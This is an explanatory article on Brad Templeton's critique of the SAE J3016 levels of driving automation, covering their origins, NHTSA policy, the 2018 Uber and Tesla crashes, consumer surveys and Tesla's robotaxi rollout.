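# Brad Templeton's criticism of the SAE levels of driving automation

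## The SAE levels and how Templeton came to oppose them

SAE International, an engineering association that began as the Society of Automotive Engineers, publishes a standard, J3016, that sorts driving automation into six levels. They run from level 0, where a person does all the driving, to level 5, where a machine drives anywhere a person could. Carmakers, journalists and regulators use the numbers as shorthand for how far a car can drive itself. Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur and writer who worked on Google's early self-driving car team, has argued since 2014 that the numbers mislead people who use them, and that SAE and the US government should drop them.

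The standard defines the levels much more carefully than the popular shorthand does. The *SAE J3016 User Guide*, a commentary for people who cite the standard, warns in its introduction that much of what they write about it is wrong. So it matters whether a criticism applies to the standard itself or only to the popular version of it.

### Who drives, and who takes over

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the latest known version of J3016, starts from the work a driver does moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events and reacting to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling, but not choosing a destination. The levels depend mainly on who does this work, including the watching, and who takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of the conditions it can handle.

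| Level and SAE name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Human | Human | Human | An ordinary car |
| 1, driver assistance | Human and system | Human | Human | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2, partial automation | System | Human | Human | Tesla Autopilot |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Human, when asked | A Honda certified in Japan |
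| 4, high automation | System | System | System | An airport people mover |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | None exists |

The two questions do not distinguish all the levels. Levels 1 and 2 differ only in whether the system controls both steering and speed or just one of them, and levels 4 and 5 differ only in where the system can drive.

Level 0 includes conventional cruise control, which holds a set speed without adjusting for the car ahead. It also includes automatic emergency braking, because that system steps in only for a moment. Adaptive cruise control is level 1 because it keeps a gap to the car ahead for as long as it is on. Combining it with a system that keeps the car in its lane makes level 2. The Drive's *The Language of Self-Driving Cars Is Dangerous* gives Tesla's Autopilot and Cadillac's Super Cruise as examples of level 2, and complains that the press often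 presents both as a higher level.

At levels 1 and 2, the human has to supervise, which means watching both the road and the system, correcting the system as soon as it errs, and doing the rest of the driving. The system need not warn the driver before it makes a mistake or disengages. SAE assigns this role based on the system's design, whatever the driver actually does. Someone who stops watching while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. The level therefore describes what the designers expect of drivers and gives no information about whether drivers do it.

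At Level 3, the human is a standby driver, or "fallback-ready user" in SAE's terms. The standby driver may look away from the road but must respond when the system alerts them to take over, and must also notice an obvious mechanical failure such as a burst tyre. SAE compares this to hearing a telephone ring without having been monitoring it. The system must keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert. In *Of the SAE's robocar "levels" only level 4 will be meaningful*, Templeton put the notice at 10 to 60 seconds.

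Real examples of level 3 are scarce. Japan's transport ministry certified a Honda that the company presented as the first of its kind, according to *SAE's vehicle automation classification system is bunk*. *The 6 Levels of Autonomous Driving Explained (2026 Edition)*, a consumer overview from Safe Self Drive dated February 2026, reports that level 3 is stalling with buyers while level 4 robotaxis spread across major cities.

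At level 4, nobody needs to be ready to take over. If something breaks, the system brings the car to a stable stop, perhaps on the shoulder or in its lane. In SAE's example, the user of a motorway feature has fallen asleep. The car may alert the user to take the wheel as the motorway ends, but it stops safely if the user doesn't respond. At level 3, a user who fell asleep would be failing to do a required job. The oldest level 4 vehicles, people movers and airport shuttles that run on enclosed courses, are decades old. Templeton prefers the example of the Navia, a slow campus shuttle with no steering wheel that went on sale in 2014.

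No level 5 vehicle exists, and Templeton doubts that anyone is trying to build one. He considers the goal absurd, and illustrates this with the example of a safari guide who left the track on private land and drove over rocks and young trees to follow a leopard. Level 5 does not require this under the 2021 version of J3016, which covers only roads open to the public, along with car parks and campuses that admit the public. A level 5 system may also pull over and wait when a snowstorm or flood would stop a competent human driver. But it must still be able to drive on every such road in its region of the world, at any hour, in any weather a typical driver could manage.

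### A feature, in a place

J3016 assigns levels to features, and only while someone is using them, although people speak of "a level 3 car". One of SAE's examples is a car with adaptive cruise control (level 1), lane centring (level 1) and a system that does all the driving in motorway traffic jams (level 3). Its owner drives to the motorway unaided, switches on the traffic jam system and becomes a standby driver, then becomes a driver again when the traffic clears. This car has no single level, but a vehicle that always drives itself does, because the feature's level is also the vehicle's.

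The manufacturer assigns the level, and no test can confirm it. SAE states explicitly that the level expresses design intent, so a prototype intended to be level 4 counts as level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel and supervises constantly. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a commentary on the website of Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who served on the SAE committee, treats the level as half of a promise that the developer makes to the public about what the feature can do.

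SAE also defines a feature's operational design domain, or ODD, as the conditions in which its designers intend it to work. These can include road type, speed, weather, lighting, time of day and geography. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives itself only within one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Except at levels 0 and 5, an accurate description of a feature needs both its level and its ODD, a pair SAE calls a "usage specification".

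A level number can badly mislead when it is given without the domain. An airport people mover is level 4 because barriers keep everything out of its way. A level 3 system that copes with mixed traffic and rain on open roads is far harder to engineer, yet it has the lower number. SAE's committee conceded in the 2021 text that the division of labour between human and machine is independent of road conditions, and that the taxonomy combines the two into one scale "for simplicity".

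Templeton's complaint that the levels leave out where a car can drive is a fair criticism of the level numbers, but less so of the current standard. When he first made it in 2014, the standard had only the vaguer notion of "driving modes", which SAE has since replaced because it left out many of the conditions that matter.

### Where the numbers came from

SAE formed its committee on automated driving in 2011. Barbara Wendling, the Mercedes-Benz engineer who chaired the group that wrote the definitions, said in the interview *Defining What Vehicle Automation Really Means* that engineers, legislators and regulators would have hindered one another without a common vocabulary.

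The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published first. Its 2013 *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles* set out levels 0 to 4. The agency wanted to make discussion clearer and to show which kinds of automation it was working on. It also thought people were confusing crash-avoidance systems, radio links between cars, and self-driving vehicles, so it placed the new technologies on one "continuum" from no automation to full self-driving. It called the crash-avoidance systems of the day building blocks for what might one day become a driverless vehicle, which is the idea Templeton objects to most.

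SAE issued its own version in January 2014. The largest change was to split NHTSA's top level, for cars that drive an entire trip by themselves, into one level for cars that can do this in some places and another for cars that can do it everywhere. NHTSA counted electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, as level 1, but the current SAE text puts such momentary interventions at level 0.

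Smith's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* announced the SAE scheme as part of a 12-page information report meant to define key concepts as automation on the roads increased. Later versions are similarly modest in purpose. The 2021 text contains no requirements and no assessment of whether a system is safe. It lists four uses for the levels: clarifying what the human driver, if there is one, has to do while the system is on; settling the scope of laws and standards; giving engineers a framework for specifications; and saving time in conversation.

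The schemes competed for more than two years, until NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) adopted SAE's definitions in September 2016, summing them up as "who does what, when". Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* described the choice of levels as contested until then, and added that manufacturers would classify their own systems while NHTSA reviewed the results and told them if it disagreed. The standard has since grown to 41 pages, though the six levels have hardly changed. It may change again, as the international standards body ISO publishes a matching version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), and lists it as due for revision.

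### Templeton and the Google car

Templeton came to this argument from inside the industry. The author's note under his Robohub article *New NHTSA Robocar regulations are a major, but positive, reversal* (2017) describes him as an entrepreneur, a self-driving car consultant, a board member of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and a teacher at Singularity University. Before that, he worked on the early team of Google's car project, now the robotaxi company Waymo, and he writes in *Welcome to Robocars.com Waymo Section* (2026) that he helped the team define its strategy and technology.

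Google first planned a car that would drive itself on the highway and occasionally hand control to its owner, which is roughly SAE's level 3. In *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths*, Templeton says that one of his main contributions was helping to push Google away from this plan and towards an urban taxi that would work in a limited area, which is level 4. By his account, Google experimented with the standby driver in 2013, concluded that it was unsafe, and decided to remove the steering wheel from its experimental cars. He later argued that level 4 is the only level worth discussing. He knows first-hand why one team gave up on level 3, but he is also defending a design he helped to choose, which may colour his account of what happened inside Google.

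Templeton first worried about how the levels would affect the law. In *A Critique of the NHTSA "Levels" for robocars* (2014), he wrote that NHTSA had suggested states hold off on level 4 in their regulations. He thought this would amount to a ban that states would take years to undo, and he feared that the levels would become an "official roadmap" for a technology whose path nobody knew. He has since claimed that none of the stages existed when NHTSA described them and that even Google did not know what it wanted to build. The first claim goes too far, because stability control, NHTSA's own example of level 1, had been compulsory on new light vehicles since the 2011 model year. He has a point about the top of the scale, since NHTSA itself knew of no prototype that could use public roads without a person in the driver's seat, ready to take control.

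He also rejects the scheme's principle of defining a vehicle by what the human in it does. In his 2017 satire, he imagines regulators in 1900 who classify motor carriages by the role of the horse. At level 2, the motor helps while the horses trot alongside. At level 3, the horses ride on a platform and must be ready to step down and pull on 10 to 20 seconds' notice.

The joke works because cars were replacing horses, and a classification built around the horse would have been useless within a generation. But it ignores the years in between, when a person sitting in a car that partly drives itself needs to know whether it is all right to look away. They can't tell that from the type of road or the speed limit, so SAE had good reason to put the question first among its purposes. Templeton does not deny that supervision matters. *A Critique of NHTSA and SAE "Levels" of self-driving*, his original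 critique, kept it as one half of a description and added the roads and speeds as the other half, which is fairly close to SAE's usage specification.

Others had objected to levels before Templeton. The 2014 critique cites a US Defense Science Board task force, which had found levels of autonomy little help in designing machines, and a paper co-written by Maarten Sierhuis, who later ran Nissan's self-driving research. The criticism has lasted. *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, a 2026 journal article by Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, covers how J3016 evolved and the criticisms of it.

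Templeton's own case against the levels developed over these writings:

- **2014:** Templeton criticises both schemes, argues that numbers falsely imply an order of development, and calls for an end to their use.
- **October 2016:** Templeton responds to NHTSA's adoption of the SAE levels by arguing that only level 4 means anything, and that a taxonomy should classify roads and conditions.
- **July 2017:** Templeton, in *Uncovered*, publishes the horse-carriage satire.
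- **September 2017:** In a review of new federal guidance for Robohub, he suggests that operating domains replace the levels.
- **April 2018:** After fatal crashes involving Tesla and Uber vehicles, Templeton argues that the levels may have played a small part in the Tesla deaths and urges NHTSA and SAE to renounce them.

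## The 2014 Navia shuttle: do the levels describe an order?

Templeton's first objection, in 2014, was to the numbering of the levels. Numbered levels suggest a sequence, so people come to expect that engineers will build them in order and that a car at any level can do everything a car at the level below can do. Templeton thought writers on the subject already took the order for granted. His main worry was that regulators who believed in the sequence would write it into law, and so use a guess about where a young technology was heading to restrict how it could develop.

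In its 2013 policy, NHTSA did expect automation to develop in roughly this order. It wrote that level 3 and 4 systems would "likely be based on level 2 technologies", with tighter integration and far better sensing. The agency planned its research in the same order, starting with requirements for level 2, then perhaps level 3, with similar work on the rest as they appeared. In 2014 Templeton argued mostly from a single product. Whether robocars grow out of driver assistance became central to his case after the crashes of 2018.

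### A shuttle with no steering wheel

In January 2014 the French firm Induct put the Navia on sale. As Templeton describes it, the shuttle had no steering wheel, could be called by phone, and drove itself among pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. It was expensive, but Induct told operators they would recover the price within two years by not paying drivers. The Navia stayed safe by going slowly. Induct advised customers to run it only on private roads, where less regulation applied, but had also demonstrated it in the pedestrian centres of European cities.

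The year before, NHTSA had written that it knew of no level 4 system. Now the Navia, a level 4 shuttle, was for sale while the agency was still planning its research on the lower levels. Templeton concluded that products had already not followed the supposed progression, since "the first real product" was at level 4.

Whether that phrase is accurate depends on what counts as real. Adaptive cruise control (level 1) was already on sale. In the same critique, Templeton mentions a level 2 product then on the market, the traffic jam assistant in the 2014 Mercedes S-Class, and NHTSA had counted a few level 2 systems in 2013. The Navia came first only if level 2 is not self-driving, which is Templeton's view but also part of what he was trying to prove. By April 2018 Templeton was saying that the Navia came first and that Tesla's Autopilot later became the first commercial level 2 system, an account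 his own Mercedes example contradicts. Strictly speaking, the Navia skipped only level 3, which was still in early testing.

Prototypes are better evidence against the sequence. In 2005 and 2007, cars finished two races run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, without human help. The only signal a team could send its car was one to abort the race. Carmakers were demonstrating level 2 autopilots from 2006, so work on the top and middle of the scale overlapped. Airport people movers, which are also level 4, are even older.

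Systems for ordinary roads and speeds have reached the market in an order closer to that of the levels. Several carmakers were selling level 2 systems by 2016, and robotaxis spread widely only years later. The Navia proves that nobody has to build the levels in order, but not that the order was a bad guess about what most people would see first.

### Three vehicles and no single ranking

The other expectation, that each level contains the one below, fares much worse. Templeton tested it on three vehicles of early 2014.

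| Vehicle | Level | Speed | Where it drives | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes traffic jam assist | 2 | Under 40 km/h | Almost all motorways, nowhere else | Supervises throughout |
| Google's car | 3 | Full road speed | Motorways and streets that Google has mapped, mostly near its offices | Takes over when asked, without urgency |
| Navia | 4 | About 20 km/h | Campuses and similar places | Nothing |

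Google's car is the fastest of the three. The Mercedes can use the most roads, because it works on nearly any motorway, while Google's car needs Google's maps. The Navia needs the least from a human but can operate in the fewest places. Someone who thought level 4 included level 2 would expect the Navia to cope with a motorway traffic jam, but it is unsuitable for motorways.

Templeton went too far in concluding that it is hard to sort even these three "into levels of any kind". They sort easily into levels 2, 3 and 4 by what the human still has to do, which is the only thing the levels measure. The levels are ordered on that measure, because at level 3 the human no longer has to watch the road, and at level 4 they no longer have to stand by either. Problems arise when people read the numbers as a ranking of speed, usefulness or engineering skill.

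He had a better point about supervision, which may not fit a single order either. In 2014 he imagined a car that drives empty but stops when it can't interpret a scene and contacts a person for help over the phone network. The helper studies a detailed image, plots a course, and watches delayed video while the car follows it, still stopping for any unexpected obstacle. If that fails, the car pulls over and waits for somebody to drive out to it. Such a car sometimes needs a human, as at level 3, but has nobody inside, as at level 4. Templeton admitted that nobody had built one. He labelled it "Level 3.5", which suggests that even a critic of the scale finds it hard to avoid using it.

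SAE International has since classified such cars. Under its 2021 text, a level 4 car may have a remote assistant, but a car that relies on a remote person to take over when it fails is level 3. The rule is clear enough, but it assigns the same level to a car that never uses remote assistance and one that uses it every day.

### What NHTSA told the states

Templeton feared a ban on level 4 because, according to the critique, NHTSA had suggested that states legalise level 3 and not level 4. Templeton wrote that this would give the order of the levels "the potential force of law".

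NHTSA advised the states on levels 3 and 4 together, recommending that they allow neither on public roads except for testing. The agency thought neither the technology nor the human side of it was ready for public use. Templeton's claim about what NHTSA recommended is therefore wrong.

It holds up better as a prediction of what the advice would do. NHTSA strongly recommended that a licensed driver sit in the driver's seat during tests, ready to take control. If a state insisted on allowing public use anyway, the agency wanted at least a specially licensed driver in that seat, available at all times. A level 3 car meets this condition because it already needs such a driver. A level 4 car could meet it only by carrying a driver it didn't need, and a shuttle without a steering wheel could not meet it at all. A state that copied the advice could therefore have allowed the public to use level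 3 cars, but not an empty taxi on its way to a passenger, even though NHTSA's own definition of level 4 covered unoccupied vehicles.

Templeton also wrote that the recommendations would ban the Navia itself. They applied to public roads, and Induct was advising its customers to stay on private ones, so the recommendations would not have affected the product as sold. They would have blocked the next step, which was taking the shuttle into town.

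NHTSA called its guidance provisional, promised to reconsider it as the technology matured, and warned that premature regulation could hold back progress. It also encouraged states to limit tests to conditions a car could handle, such as motorways or areas with light traffic. The same document therefore contained something close to the approach Templeton wanted in place of levels. Templeton was careless about the law again in October 2016, when he complained that the levels had "just been encoded into law". Mobility Engineering Technology reported at the time that the federal policy adopting them was guidance.

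The 2017 satire about horse-drawn carriages makes the legal worry clearer. Templeton's imaginary regulators want drivers to control the motor with reins and a whip because coachmen know how to use them, and his imaginary California refuses to permit any carriage without a horse. If officials define a machine by what it replaces, the version that replaces it completely looks like the most extreme one, even though a plain motor carriage is surely easier to build than one that hoists its horses on and off the road.

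### The 2016 verdict, ten years on

By October 2016 Templeton not only disputed the order of the levels but dismissed nearly all of them. He argued that Levels 0 and 1 were existing cars and needed no new names. He accepted that Level 2 was real, but thought a driver who supervised it properly got little more than a better cruise control, perhaps a less relaxing one. Failing to supervise it was dangerous, and the better the system drove, the more tempted people were to stop watching. A day later he added that NHTSA had shut down an attempt by the start-up comma.ai to build an add-on autopilot, partly over the same concern.

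Templeton expected level 3 to be short-lived if it worked at all, since people would soon want a car that could drive empty. He called it a poor version of level 4 because he thought a level 3 car must be able to stop safely when its driver doesn't respond. Under SAE's 2021 text, however, a level 3 system may have that ability but isn't expected to. He thought level 5 probably needed a machine as intelligent as a person, and that no company had a financial reason to build one. That left level 4 as the only interesting class, which isn't enough for a useful taxonomy. He expected the other levels to be "at best footnotes of history".

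He was right about level 4. No robotaxi service of any size existed when he wrote, and robotaxis have since spread across major cities. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, was still explaining to general readers why level 5 is so hard. Both developments fit the 2016 verdict well.

Level 3 looks much like the footnote Templeton predicted, though perhaps for a different reason. According to Safe Self Drive, it is stalling with consumers, but the level 4 vehicles now spreading are taxis, so car buyers are hardly choosing them over level 3 cars. They may be choosing level 2 instead. Mercedes-Benz, whose traffic jam assistant was Templeton's level 2 example in 2014, is bringing its new MB.Drive Assist Pro to the United States, starting with an early access programme in some California cities in December 2026. According to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle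 News*, the system drives from point to point but is still driver assistance. One launch is thin evidence for a trend, but it shows how much driving a carmaker can now automate while still requiring the driver to pay attention.

Templeton's verdict has held up worst for level 2, which he considered uninteresting because it was unsafe. *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), a post on a blog about automated vehicle safety, proposes a formal "level 2+" for level 2 systems that can also change their route at junctions and interchanges, and recommends that regulators treat them like level 3. It argues that these systems are already on the road and hurting people, so regulating them will matter more over the next ten years than regulating driverless taxis. Templeton would agree about the danger. But if level 2 is both dangerous and widely sold, regulators need a word for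 it, and he was wrong to dismiss the category because the systems in it are unsafe.

### SAE's disclaimer

SAE International answers that the levels never described an order. A clause in its 2021 text calls them "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are names, like bus numbers. It says they imply no "hierarchy in terms of relative merit, technology sophistication, or order of deployment". The same clause forbids fractions such as 2.5, which would make sense only on a scale.

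Templeton says SAE added language of this kind in the second edition of the standard, "partly at my urging". SAE had already denied part of the charge in 2014, when it wrote in *Automated Driving*, a leaflet about the first edition, that the levels "imply no particular order of market introduction". The full clause seems to have come later than Templeton remembers. In the second edition, SAE International's *J3016* (2016), the passages that now stand on either side of it are consecutive. The clause was in place by March 2021, when Liza Dixon, who researches how people and machines interact, posted it on Twitter. Templeton may have had other wording in mind, since he mentioned a disclaimer as early as October 2016. His urging may also have helped SAE widen its denial from market order to merit and sophistication.

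SAE has not been consistent, either. It advertised "a step-wise progression through the levels" on the front of its 2014 leaflet, and still used nearly the same words in the 2021 text when explaining how it had adapted an earlier German scheme. SAE could fairly reply that the steps refer to the human's role and not to dates, but a reader in a hurry is unlikely to make that distinction.

This is roughly why Templeton called the disclaimer "Very good, but not enough". He had written in 2016 that people will read the levels as a progression as long as they are numbers. His own advice in 2014 supports his point, since he told readers that the full standard cost $70 and that the chart was enough. SAE's leaflet had the disclaimer on the same page as the chart but allowed anyone to copy the chart without it, and the chart became famous without the disclaimer.

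Some later evidence suggests that he was right about readers. The Next Web (2021) admitted that carmakers and the media, itself included, had treated the levels as a race. It blamed the word "level" for making people think of a video game, in which players win by completing each stage in turn. It also complained that companies were selling "Level 2 plus", a label that SAE's clause rules out. This is testimony from inside the trade, not a measurement of public belief. Still, a 2026 headline about what it would take for a level 4 Waymo to be a level 5 shows that people still think of the levels as a ladder.

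SAE replaced the 2021 edition in September 2026. The old names for levels 2 to 5 were "partial", "conditional", "high" and "full", which sound like increasing amounts of one thing. In the new edition, SAE describes each level by what the human has to do. Level 2, for example, is now driver support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary". SAE made the change to help people understand how the levels differ, and kept the numbers 0 to 5.

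## The 2018 crashes: do the levels confuse driver assistance with self-driving?

Two fatal crashes in March 2018 prompted Templeton to go beyond calling the levels inaccurate. In April he argued that they may have contributed to deaths.

On the night of 18 March, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber wanted the system to drive without a human one day, but an employee still sat behind the wheel to supervise it. Five days later, in Mountain View, California, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its motorway lane, sped up to about 70 miles per hour and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver, Walter Huang.

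Uber's car was a robocar prototype, probably intended to be level 4, and Tesla's Autopilot was level 2 driver assistance. Both cars needed a human to watch the road, and neither human was watching.

### A "small, but real role"

Templeton argued that the levels encourage an attitude to level 2 systems that played a "small, but real role" in the Tesla deaths, though elsewhere in the essay he called the role only "possible" and "minor". He blamed two kinds of confusion on the use of a single scale for both driver assistance and robocars.

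The first confusion is among drivers. Tesla regularly warned its customers that Autopilot was not self-driving, but they ignored the warnings. Templeton suspected that some imagined they had "almost a robocar" because level 2 sounds partway to level 4.

The levels can also confuse everyone else. If people think of a Tesla as a lower level of robocar, they may see a Tesla driver's death as evidence that robocars are dangerous and want the government to slow Waymo down. Templeton thought this would be a serious mistake, since a robocar uses its own detailed map and would not follow badly painted lines into a barrier. He was more sympathetic to people who were nervous about Waymo because of the Uber crash, though he pointed out that the two teams were very different.

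He thought the levels were only part of the problem. Tesla made clear in its manuals and on its start-up screen that the driver had to watch constantly, but it also charged $5,000 for a "full self driving" package that did not yet exist. Buyers got extra sensors and a promise of future software. Tesla checked that drivers were paying attention only by requiring an occasional light tug on the steering wheel, while some rivals used a camera to watch the driver's eyes. Other carmakers had wanted to look like part of the self-driving race since about 2010, when the press began to write that the car's future belonged to Silicon Valley.

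Two copies of Templeton's essay differ on how much blame the levels may deserve. On his blog, he wrote that they "may not be to blame for the confusion", but in the copy he published on Robohub, he wrote that they may not be to blame for "all the confusion". In both, he faults NHTSA and SAE for not doing their best to counter it, which is easier to defend than a charge of causing deaths.

### What the investigators found

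In February 2020, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, concluded that Autopilot had steered the Tesla towards the barrier because of the system's limitations. Huang did not react, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. The board also found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers had made it easier for him to stop paying attention. It did not list the SAE levels among the causes.

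The board also used the levels in its remedies, recommending that NHTSA work with SAE on standards for monitoring the drivers of cars with level 2 automation. The investigators evidently found the category useful for identifying which cars needed fixing.

Relying too much on Autopilot is roughly what Templeton's argument predicts, but drivers can do so without a mistaken belief about robocars. Documents released by the NTSB show that Huang had told his wife that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier before, so he knew that the system could fail there. Templeton gives a simpler explanation in his own essay, which is that Autopilot could cruise along a motorway for long enough to lull people into a false sense of security, and that would happen even to a driver who had never heard of level 2.

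The Uber crash makes the simpler explanation more likely. Uber was paying the woman behind the wheel to supervise a prototype, so she almost certainly knew that the car needed supervision. Yet she was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing the risks poorly, overseeing its operators badly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. If people stop watching the road even when that is their job, better labels would probably not have saved many Tesla drivers.

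The levels could still have played a small role. Accident investigators look for the causes of a single crash, and would be unlikely to detect a faint effect of official vocabulary on how a whole country thinks about Autopilot. But Templeton offered no evidence for that effect beyond the confusion he saw around him, and Huang's case is a poor example of it.

### People are confused, but by what?

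The evidence for the confusion itself is better. In July 2018, a few months after the crashes, *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*, by Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, compared SAE's terms with plainer ones that the team had devised for consumers. The team came from MIT's AgeLab and the magazine publisher Consumer Reports. They recruited through MIT-run websites and analysed answers from 292 experienced drivers who owned a car. The drivers' average age was over 60, so the sample was not typical of the public.

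Each person read the names and definitions of six kinds of automation, in random order. For each kind, they ticked the tasks they would still have to do: accelerating and braking, steering, watching the surroundings, responding in an emergency, or none of these. Of the 292 people, 111 saw SAE's wording and 181 saw one of three versions of the new wording. The researchers marked each answer out of five, then compared SAE's terms with the best-scoring new term of each kind.

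| SAE's name (level) | Best-scoring new name | Which wording produced more accurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| No driving automation (0) | Intervention technology | SAE's |
| Driver assistance (1) | Assisted driving | New |
| Partial driving automation (2) | Supervised driving | No significant difference |
| Conditional driving automation (3) | Self-driving test vehicle | New |
| High driving automation (4) | Conditional self-driving | SAE's |
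| Full driving automation (5) | Driverless | No significant difference |

The new wording succeeded in two cases and failed in two, even though the researchers had picked the best of three attempts. One of the successes is doubtful because a test vehicle with a professional supervisor isn't equivalent to a level 3 car. The level 2 result matters most for Templeton. Calling the system "supervised driving" and stating that it needs human supervision did not help significantly.

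People understood neither set well. The average score was 2.77 out of five, and tossing a coin for every box would average 2.5. Respondents did best near the ends of the scale, so Seppelt and colleagues suggested telling consumers only whether they are "driving" or "riding". That is close to Templeton's division between driver assistance and robocars, and it is his strongest support from the survey. But the survey does not test his main complaint, that the ladder of levels misleads people, because it showed SAE names such as "partial driving automation" without the numbers and in random order.

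Later surveys asked about products people could buy. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, asked roughly 2,000 drivers what would be safe to do with five level 2 systems, identified only by name. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name.

In 2022 the IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of three driver-assistance systems. Among users of Cadillac's Super Cruise, 53% said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three systems are level 2, so the level cannot explain why Super Cruise users were over four times as likely as Nissan's to say this. Design, marketing and the kind of person who buys each car are more likely explanations. Super Cruise,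 for instance, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel.

The levels could still slightly increase misunderstanding of all these systems. To find out, researchers could show the SAE chart to half of a group of drivers and then ask everyone what they are allowed to do while Autopilot is on. None of these surveys did that, so they show that many people misunderstand driver assistance and that a brand name can make it worse, but they don't show whether the levels contribute.

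There is even less evidence for the second confusion, in which people blame robocars for crashes involving driver assistance. Templeton's evidence was that robocar companies had to remind the press that the Tesla was not a self-driving car. In April 2018, the motoring association AAA found that 73% of American drivers were too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 63% in late 2017. That fits his worry, but Uber's self-driving prototype had just killed a pedestrian, which would be enough to frighten people even if they knew the Tesla was not self-driving.

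### Are they two technologies?

Templeton's argument about confusion rests on a claim about engineering. He thinks a single scale is wrong because robocars are not an improved form of driver assistance. He wrote that a robocar is not an autopilot made 10, 100 or even 1,000 times better, and that building one takes "different ways of thinking". When a reader proposed a scheme with just two levels, he rejected that too, replying that an escalator is not a different level of people mover from a lift.

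The difference in reliability between driver assistance and self-driving is easy to underestimate. If a system made a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to correct it about once a month, and might well think it excellent. A fleet of robotaxis covering half a million miles a week would make 500 such mistakes a week, with nobody on board to correct them. By comparison, American drivers travel roughly 80 million miles for each road death.

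Templeton also thought the two kinds of system needed different methods. The Autopilot of 2018 followed lane markings and ignored stop signs and red lights, because the driver was there to deal with them. A robocar used a map to decide where it was and where to go, and treated lane markings as one clue among several. IEEE Spectrum's *Totally Autonomous Cars May Not Evolve From Semi-Autonomous Ones* reported an earlier version of his case, in which he said the first robocars would carry the greatest risk, so their makers would do everything reasonable to make them safe. The magazine took this to mean equipping them with laser sensors (lidar), radar, cameras and detailed maps, at first without regard to cost.

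Carmakers had at times treated driver assistance and self-driving as separate. Templeton recalls that when Google was pushing Nevada to adopt the first robocar regulations, the car companies insisted that the rules had nothing to do with them, and the law exempted their driver assistance projects. They wanted to avoid regulation, so their position is weak evidence about the engineering. Templeton says that many of them also liked the idea of a progression from driver assistance to self-driving, because their expertise in driver assistance would give them a lead.

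Templeton admits that driver assistance and self-driving technology overlap. Robocars have always used radars developed for driver assistance, some also use its short-range ultrasonic sensors, and both kinds of car use computer vision. In the earlier article, he wrote that parts of a driver-assistance system could remain in a robocar as a backup that pulls it over. He still argued that "official taxonomies should declare them to be disjoint", so that developers and the public would adjust their expectations. This is an odd thing to ask of a technical standard, because it would have to draw a sharper line than he believes exists.

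Demand for Tesla's software has since weakened part of the earlier case. IEEE Spectrum summed up that part as nobody wanting to pay for systems they still have to supervise, and Templeton pointed out that only 1 to 2% of buyers chose adaptive cruise control as a separate option. Drivers still have to supervise Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable successor to Autopilot, but it had 1.48 million active subscriptions in the second quarter of 2026, 56% more than a year before.

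### Tesla tries the other route

In 2018, Templeton named Tesla as the most prominent company that disagreed with him. Tesla planned to keep improving the software in its customers' cars until nobody had to supervise it. It also relied on cameras instead of lidar. If driver assistance can't grow into a robocar, Tesla's plan should have failed.

It has not failed. Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front seat as a safety monitor, and started removing the monitors in January 2026. In September it added the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, reports that the Cybercab was operating in Austin and Dallas at the start of December and was due to start in Miami on the 10th. In October, NHTSA opened a review of a petition accusing Tesla's robotaxis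 of speeding in school zones. The *ODI Resume* (2026) that opened the review puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles.

Waymo, which took the route Templeton recommended, is still well ahead of Tesla. Its cars averaged 3.9 million miles a week without a human driver in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla's best week up to mid-October was 558,000 miles, about a seventh of that. But in Austin, Tesla's 438,000 miles that week beat Waymo's spring average of 406,000.

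Tesla's total is harder to determine. On 2 December the company announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari could not tell whether that included supervised driving. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts nearly 2 million driverless miles through September. To reach 10 million nine weeks later, Tesla would have had to average almost 900,000 miles a week. It was growing fast enough for that to be possible, but supervised miles may well account for part of the total.

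In July Tesla said that its unsupervised robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). That claim depends largely on what Tesla counts as "notable". Motorhead found 24 driverless crashes in NHTSA's records from May to September, including three a month from May to July. That is about one crash for every 80,000 driverless miles, and one of them put somebody in hospital.

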